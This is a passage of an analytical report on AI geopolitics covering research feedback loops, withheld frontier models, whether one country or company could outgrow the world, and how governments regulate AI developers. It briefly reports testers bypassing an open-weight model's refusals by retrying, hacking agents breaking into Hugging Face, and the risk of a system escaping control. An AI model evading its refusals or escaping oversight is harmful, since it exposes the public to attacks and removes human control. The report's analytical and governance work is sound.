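They put the return to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and use 6.5 for the gain from better algorithms. Each extra point of capability therefore has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

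Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.6, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total gain would eventually be about two and a half times the original. Progress would keep accelerating on its own only if the product were above 1, because each round would then be larger than the last.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, and everything else in the calculation stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the present 9% already exceeds. If it has grown only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

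Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak at present but getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors who work there call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and the developer spends it on more chips. This loop favours the developers that already earn the most.

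### Models that developers keep to themselves

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. It said only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

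Restrictions like these widen the gap between what a developer has and what others can use. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models match it six months after the release. The developer then has a nine-month lead over people who rely on open-weight models, but only a three-month lead over its own customers. If the developer leaves an ability out of the public version, its customers also wait nine months for that ability.

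Those nine months could become longer, because rivals cannot train on answers that a model refuses to give. Epoch AI lists this among the ways leading developers could make it harder for others to keep up. A developer that automated its research would have another reason to withhold its best model, since selling access would help competitors automate theirs.

There is also a strong case for restricting hacking tools. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it, and users can remove most of its safeguards. V4-Pro refused some tasks in AISI's tests, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare.

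Defenders don't have long to prepare. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who can already use the strongest closed models are best placed to prepare. OpenAI chooses who gets the full version of Astra, so it also chooses which companies and governments can use it to find their own weaknesses first.

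## Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI models may last only a few months, so whoever holds it would have to turn it into a more durable advantage, which might be a much larger economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output and so gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other states would use force to stop the leader. Even a much larger economy would not by itself overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

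### How a lead in output could grow

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, meaning by a fairly steady percentage each year. If two countries with outputs of 60 and 40 both grow 3% a year, the larger one still produces 60% of their combined output a century later.

AGI and capable robots could change this. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take about twenty years to raise and train. With AGI it could spend the output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more chips and robots. That alone would make growth faster but steady. Growth would keep accelerating if some of the new workers did research that made the others more productive. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

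Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table uses k = 0.001 a year:

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
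| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

In the equation, the larger economy's output becomes infinite eight months after the last row. A real economy would run short of energy, materials or new ideas long before that, so the equation can describe only the early part of an acceleration.

The leader could still pull far ahead even if output never becomes infinite. At 3% growth, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same growth path and eventually double their output every two years, the follower will still be 14 years behind, but that lag will equal seven doublings, so the leader will produce about 128 times as much.

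The result depends on how strong the feedback is. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, and the larger economy again started at 6% a year, its share after 15 years would be about 66% instead of 86%. Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback in an economy run by machines.

### Trade and the need for half the world's output

The larger country grows faster in this model because each country relies on its own resources. Countries that trade freely behave more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it started at 25 and traded with nobody, while the rest of the world started at 75 and traded together, its share would fall to 10% within ten years under the same equation.

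Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could act alone. He thinks a lead in AI might give the United States that share, and compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about 1 to 3. A similar eightfold gain would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States about 72% of world output. The same calculation would give China two thirds.

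Britain's rise is a weak basis for forecasting that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Britain started from almost nothing, took four centuries, and never came close to outproducing everyone else combined. Even in 1950, when war had wrecked most of its industrial rivals, the United States produced only about 27% of world output, by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates.

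An alliance could pass half of world output more easily than a single country could. On Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce slightly over half. But their share is only a little over a third at purchasing power parity, which is a better guide to what a bloc could build for itself.

### Could the leader afford to cut itself off?

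No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips alone depend on firms in several countries. Davidson accepts that ending trade would be very expensive, but thinks a fast-growing leader might do it anyway. If output fell by two thirds everywhere, a leader with 60% of the total would still have 60%. It would need 37 years to recover at 3% growth, but only about 19 months if output doubled every year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

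This reply assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would have 43% of total output, and the equation would then favour the others.

Robots are one example of how uneven the damage could be. Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would cost nearly three times as much to make without Chinese parts, according to Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*, citing Bloomberg. Even so, in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and their components, according to ANTĐ's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*.

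### Could the leader stop others from copying?

Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to discover, and copying is usually cheaper. He doubts that any government could keep every chip or robot away from foreign engineers who wanted to take it apart.

The leader's own companies would also work against such a policy. Suppose the leader produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world produces 40. One of the leader's companies then sells robot technology abroad, which adds 1 unit to the leader's output and 3 to the rest of the world's. The leader is richer, but its share has fallen from 60% to slightly under 59%. A government aiming for dominance would have to block thousands of such deals that its own companies want to make.

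These deals would be very profitable because AI can't build much without factories. A country that led in AI would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's machines, raw materials and skilled manual workers would be elsewhere. For example, Davidson expects American AI systems to instruct workers in German factories on how to build advanced robots. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. If several American AI companies competed for the work, German firms could keep much of the profit.

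He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks a small group might make that effort after seizing the American government and using obedient AI to run the economy. To outgrow authoritarian countries, a US-led alliance might also make such an effort by extending the current controls on chip exports. Forethought considers the alliance scenario more likely.

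Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks diffusion would be much weaker than this, partly because people would still copy at human speed. If a company needed two years to take apart a foreign machine and build its own version, a leader progressing at 100 times today's pace would make 200 years' worth of progress in the meantime, and the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it.

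Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to decline once AI does the research. Few or no people would know the important secrets, so rivals would have almost nobody to hire away or bribe, and a human spy could not get a job on a research team of AI systems. He thinks the leader could keep its AI systems from leaking more easily than it could keep a whole industry quiet, and that it would be harder to hack because its AI would be better.

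Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but thinks companies give away more by selling products and showing what they can do. The followers would also have their own AI. If it made copying ten times faster, the two-year job would take about ten weeks, though the leader would still make 20 years' worth of progress in that time. Copying would keep pace only if it sped up as much as discovery did. Davidson concedes that copying might be too slow if the leader were six months ahead during a very rapid intelligence explosion. He expects that explosion to end eventually, after which followers could get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had years of growth ahead, the followers would have time to catch up.

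The disagreement can be expressed in two quantities: how far behind the follower is, and how quickly output doubles. The table assumes that two countries follow the same path, one behind the other:

| Follower's lag | Leader's share if output doubles every two years | Every six months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 years | 67% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
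| 6 months | 54% | 67% | 98% |
| 1 month | 51% | 53% | 67% |

If copying cuts the lag to six months, the countries would stay almost equal if output doubled every two years, but the leader would be overwhelmingly ahead if it doubled every month. Kokotajlo expects something closer to the right-hand column, and he thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

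### Who would be left behind next?

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world could later split, with one part outgrowing the other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the original 51.

Davidson gives several reasons why they might join anyway. Some people take the risk, as coup plotters do even though a successful coup makes the next one more likely. AI might also let members make promises they could not later break. He finds two other replies more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

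An alliance has no government above its members, so the reply about governments doesn't apply to it. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25% of world output and the allies in his bloc about 25.5%. A small gain from AI would give the United States more than half of the bloc's output, so the allies would have good reason to ask what would happen to them afterwards. Shared values might reassure them less than Davidson supposes, since the United States imposed new tariffs on nearly all of them in 2025.

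### What happened after Britain industrialised?

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it tried to stop others from copying it. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Neither measure worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and soon helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island.

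The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated countries' shares of world manufacturing in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982):

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 13.6% |
| United States | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 32.0% |
| Germany | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| China | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 3.6% |

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose more than fivefold in 80 years, though the early figures are rough. By 1913 the United States and Germany had both overtaken Britain. Its share peaked at less than a quarter, which was still enough to help it defeat China in two wars and build the largest empire in history.

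This record supports Davidson's worry about diffusion, but it doesn't show what would happen if growth were very fast. Britain's economy grew about 2% a year in the nineteenth century, so it took 35 years to double. A country of the same size that was 50 years behind would still have produced more than a third as much as Britain. Britain also had under 3% of the world's people, so larger countries could outproduce it once they had learned its methods. If robots did the work, a small population would no longer limit the leader's output.

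Not every country caught up, either. China's economy grew nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting techniques that richer countries already used, but its reforms began two centuries after Britain industrialised. Output per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has widened.

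Robots could repeat this pattern, because they save less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $15,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $40,000, but not one paid $3,000. Diffusion might therefore keep Germany and Japan close to the leader while doing little for Mali. In that case, several rich states would share power, and most other countries would have less of it than now.

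### Do economists expect a growth explosion?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the gap that industrial countries opened over the rest of the world. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI will cause a second one. It doesn't settle the question and largely leaves out AGI, but it collects estimates of how much AI short of AGI could add to output.

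These include estimates by Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, the consultancy PwC, and Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. The right-hand column shows what would happen to the American share of world output, starting from 26%, if the United States got the whole gain and other countries got nothing:

| Estimate | Extra output after ten years | American share |
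|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9 to 1.6% | 26% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 27% |
| PwC | 1 to 15% | 26 to 29% |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20 to 45% | 30 to 34% |

Even if the United States received all the benefits, the highest estimate would leave it far short of half of world output. In the Council of Economic Advisers' collection, only Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate would produce Davidson's result. Hanson calculated that the economy could grow 45% or more a year if machines could do everything people do, doubling output in less than two years.

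In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that within ten years businesses would find it profitable to use AI for tasks making up about 4.6% of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. He got his low figure by multiplying the two, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7%. Extra investment raises output somewhat further. His inputs came from studies of AI tools available around 2023, so the share of tasks is probably too low for the models of late 2026. But that share would have to be many times higher before his method produced anything like explosive growth.

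The White House economists say the investment boom seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because AI-related investment raised American output at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This doesn't follow, because Acemoglu's low estimate was of what AI would add once businesses were using it. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody later finds a profitable use for it.

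Slow steps could also limit growth in the wider economy, just as waiting for experiments limits AI research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) that tasks AI can't speed up can hold back the whole economy even if machines do everything else. Davidson assumes that AI and robots will eventually do all the work, so his conclusion doesn't contradict the low estimates. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect even AGI to accelerate growth much.

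### Who has the robots?

Superexponential growth would require machines that can build more machines, and China is installing most of the world's new industrial robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan 36,219, South Korea 30,000 and Germany fewer than 25,000.

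These figures show where companies use robots, which isn't always where the robots are made. Japan, for example, exports most of the robots it produces. But Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about a third of the world total even before counting their exports. China's output of industrial robots rose another 32.3% in the first ten months of 2026, according to official statistics reported in *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (王, 2026).

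China leads by even more in humanoid robots, although estimates of shipments vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two counts of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, one of 19,100 and one of more than 22,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. Chinese companies have about 97% of the market in both the lowest and highest counts. China also makes up to 90% of the permanent magnets used in the robots' rotating joints, and about 40% of the precision bearings and sensors.

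Few of these robots do useful work yet. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotic-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that only a few thousand did real work. Most of the others were for entertainment. China's industry is also less automated than its total number of robots suggests. It has 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 449 in Germany, according to The Robot Report.

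The United States has the advantage in AI itself. It had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, though the count covers only publicly known systems. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, where the government supplies much more of the money. Xataka reports that American companies still lead in the software that controls robots.

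Each country therefore has more than half of only one of these two things that a self-expanding economy would need. If good software were scarcer, the United States would be better placed, because it could eventually build or buy the machines. If factories and parts were scarcer, China's ability to produce millions of robots might matter more than a lag of several months in AI. China's government seems to be planning for the second case. Its economic plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of industry, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

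### Making a temporary lead permanent

A country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead. Its growth would slow as it approached the limits of what technology can do, and followers could reach the same limits later. Davidson suggests that it could stay ahead by claiming resources that nobody yet controls, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

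Suppose the leader produces 90% of world output and has taken 90% of the solar system's usable energy and materials by the time its technology stops improving. Followers could eventually match its technology, but they would have only a ninth of its resources to use it on, so the temporary lead would have become permanent.

It is less clear whether space could create dominance in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw the danger and hurried to claim their own. But the first country to reach those resources could get a disproportionate share. The American company SpaceX launched roughly 80% or more of the mass that the world put into orbit in 2024, although the United States has about a quarter of world output.

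The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but since 2015 American law has allowed companies to own what they extract there. Neither would restrain a country powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Until a country became that powerful, rivals could threaten its launch sites and spacecraft. China showed in 2007 that it could destroy a satellite with a missile.

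### Could a single company do it?

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might get by being the first to automate research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's high-quality cognitive labour. To produce more than everyone else, it would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and buildings.

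Davidson puts the world's stock of physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times its yearly output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that built more machines. He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

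and passes the rest of the world. But Davidson's own estimate for the period just after AGI is a doubling time of about one year. After nine months, the company would then have

$1 trillion × 2^0.75 = about $1.7 trillion

or less than half of 1% of what everyone else owned. At that pace it would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything.

A trillion dollars is less far-fetched than it sounds, since four American technology companies together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026. Monthly doubling is much harder to believe. The world's capital now produces about a quarter of its own value each year, with the help of billions of workers. Even if the company reinvested everything, its capital would have to produce its own value every month to double that fast, which is 48 times today's rate.

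Davidson later decided that the nine months should start when the software intelligence explosion ends. The company would then have much better AI and more time to improve its robots, so he now thinks a very short doubling time is more plausible. A company could also prevent diffusion more easily than a country, because its managers could refuse any sale that would help others catch up.

A company with superintelligence would still need other companies' machines and know-how, at least at first. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits in exchange for its chip-making equipment, or wait a few months and deal with the second-best AI developer instead. Kokotajlo thinks the company would get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. This would take time, and the company would have to persuade its government not to intervene while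 it acquired more industry than any country has.

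## Will governments absorb, restrain or depend on the leading AI firms?

A company could outgrow the rest of the world only if its own government let it. Governments can regulate an AI developer, break it up or take it over, but they could also come to rely on it so heavily that they no longer dared to.

### What each side holds

A state has soldiers and police, makes the laws and collects taxes. It also controls access to land and the electricity grid, so it can delay a data centre without passing any law about AI. The companies have the models, the staff who know how to improve them, and most of the computing capacity. They can't move their existing data centres abroad, but their researchers can resign. If a government seized a developer today and the staff left, its model would be out of date within months. Seizure would be more rewarding if AI systems did the research, because the government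 would acquire those systems along with the computers.

Companies also have money, and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expects AI to make money more useful in politics. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she points out that a billionaire who wants a large staff has to find people willing and able to do the work. With capable AI, he could pay for more computing instead. She imagines political parties using AI systems to choose candidates, when large technology companies have biased those systems in their own favour. Elections would continue, but mostly between candidates those companies liked. A developer with a big lead might also become one of the few suppliers of AI to the government and the army. Officials would find it hard to punish a company whose systems they used every day.

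### A company that ruled India

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the English East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. The Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. The Company used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more territory that it could tax. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

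The East India Company still depended on Parliament for its charter and on the Royal Navy at sea. When it ran short of cash in 1772, it had to ask the government for help, and Parliament lent it £1.4 million in return for more control over how it ran Bengal. A law of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the Crown took over its territory and army the following year.

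Parliament was able to take over the East India Company because the Company's directors, shareholders and charter were in London, within Parliament's reach, while its army was in India. The leading American AI developers also have their headquarters and much of their computing capacity in their home country. But the takeover came 85 years after Parliament first imposed controls, and the Company conquered most of India in the meantime. An AI developer that supplied its own country's army would also have an advantage that the Company never had.

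### The break-up of Standard Oil

By about 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining. In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which is still the main US law against monopolies and cartels. Two years later Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust, but Rockefeller reorganised the business in New Jersey, which had friendlier laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered Standard to split into 34 companies.

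The government could break up Standard Oil without harming itself because it did not need the company to stay whole. The refineries worked just as well under separate boards, and competitors with access to new oil fields had already cut Standard's share of refining to about 64%. Rockefeller himself grew richer from the break-up, because he received shares in the new companies and their price rose.

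A frontier model is harder to divide than a chain of refineries, because half a model is useless. A court could instead order a developer to license its model to competitors, or separate an AI laboratory from a cloud business. But American judges have recently avoided break-ups even where the parts would be easy to separate. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to make Google sell its advertising exchange, although the court had found that Google held an illegal monopoly. She ordered Google to make its tools work with an open industry standard and to accept six years of monitoring. Remedies like this leave the company whole and require continued oversight.

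### The government as the only customer

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, but private organisations did much of the work. DuPont built and operated the main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government spent about $2 billion, owned the main sites and what they produced, and was the only possible buyer. DuPont had no bomb business of its own to protect, and it stopped running the plant in 1946.

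AI developers' customers pay them tens of billions of dollars a year, and the developers or their partners already own the equipment. Four technology companies planned to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. A government could hardly hire such companies on DuPont's terms. It could still merge their AI projects by law, or use emergency powers to make them fill its orders first.

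### Should there be just one Western project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if a single project replaced the competing ones in the United States and allied countries. It describes the overall effect as very unclear, but tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

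Merging the Western companies into one project would end the race between them, which tempts them to neglect safety. Forethought thinks this gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow the race and because competitors have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the companies' chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

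Security involves a similar trade-off. A single merged project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to try harder.

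The effect on control is easier to predict. A single project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose its wrongdoing. No competitor would force it to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Parliament-style checks, or a rule letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, could reduce the danger. But the project would follow such rules only as long as its leaders chose to or someone could make them, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

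Supporters of a merger argue more convincingly that it would reduce the risk of an accident. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23%. A slow, bureaucratic project would also suit people who think AI is advancing too fast. The projects' risks aren't really independent, though, because developers use similar methods and would make some of the same mistakes. A merger could also raise the risk above 5% for the remaining project if nobody outside it could find its errors.

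Much of the disagreement is about which danger is worse. People who mainly fear an AI system that nobody controls will want fewer projects, while people who worry more about whoever controls it will want several. Merging projects is also much harder to undo than to postpone, because the merged project's leaders would have both the best AI and the closest ties to the government that was supposed to supervise them.

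### What Washington has done so far

The Trump administration has not merged the companies, and most of what it asks of them is voluntary. In August 2026 it agreed with leading developers that they could submit their most capable closed models for up to 30 days of government review before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration did not plan to publish the rules. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the test may be classified. During a review, the developer's staff would reportedly have only limited access to the model. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that are almost ready for release, so the arrangement doesn't cover the preceding months, when a developer may already be using the model internally.

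On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking. Each also promises to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

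A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the force's job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. The officials who are supposed to restrain the companies therefore also want them to win.

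The force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the main ones. The companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by then. The accord does not penalise a company that misses a date.

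The accord could still gain legal force. Arnold & Porter note that regulators can act against a company that deceives the public by breaking its published commitments, and that courts may come to treat the four layers of control as the normal standard of care. Customers could also require these controls in contracts, including with developers that never signed the accord. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices, and Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* on 30 September that the agency was investigating the industry.

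The August arrangement appears to leave out open-weight models, which spares their developers the delay. But Nolan reports that some of these smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that the government has approved. She also reports that unnamed "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful systems. A government that chose those partners without publishing its reasons would have considerable influence over who got ahead.

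### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest clash between a government and an AI developer came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that the models were dangerous and the second that they were essential.

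Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth carried out the supply-chain threat. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court declined to suspend a related order. By the end of September, Anthropic had signed the accord with Trump.

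The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because other developers were willing to replace it, although Trump allowed six months for the change, which suggests that switching was not easy. Anthropic could refuse because it had plenty of private customers and could appeal to an independent court. The company would have had a much stronger position if it had been the only supplier, but nobody would have been able to refuse if the state had run the only AI project.

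### Brussels and the American states

The European Commission has more formal power over the developers than the US government has claimed for itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and, in serious cases, restrict its sale or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with $70 billion in revenue. But the Commission's power is limited because most of the leading developers are American. They could withhold their best models from Europe, and the US government might retaliate on their behalf.

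California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to commission an audit. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to any developer that wants customers in those states, wherever it is based. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, so the states' power to restrain the companies depends partly on the courts.

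These rules also tend to apply late in a model's life cycle. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI governance which found that regulators concentrate on how organisations deploy, run and monitor AI, after developers have made the main design choices. A regulator that looks mainly at released products will have trouble restraining a company whose power comes from models it does not release.

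### When rivals agree to slow down

Developers could also restrain one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI was improving faster than safety work, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

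- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, like that of employees, to its systems and training. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

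The argument for an agreement is that rivals in a race can all gain by spending less. In the contest between two equal rivals described earlier, each spends 50 units to get an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. If both agree to spend only 10, their chances stay the same and each saves 40. They could use the savings and the extra time to make their systems safer. Without an agreement, a company that slows down alone risks losing its customers.

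To customers, an agreement among AI developers to slow down for safety looks like a cartel. Competition makes developers spend heavily on better models and sell them cheaply. If they all agreed to spend less, they could keep more of their revenue while customers waited longer for improvements. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat an agreement solely to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits, so a good safety reason might not save it. Courts would probably be more lenient if the companies shared safety research and each set its own timetable.

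*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already raised this problem in June. Amodei acknowledged it in his essay and suggested that the government might mediate or waive the law. Within about a week, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Public agreement that the industry should slow down doesn't prove that the companies made a deal to do so.

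AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called the bid "moat-digging" because he thinks regulation combined with an exemption would keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request a ruse. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes other current and former officials who think existing law permits genuine cooperation on safety. In 2014, for example, American regulators said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That guidance doesn't cover agreements about when to release a model or how fast to improve it.

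### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

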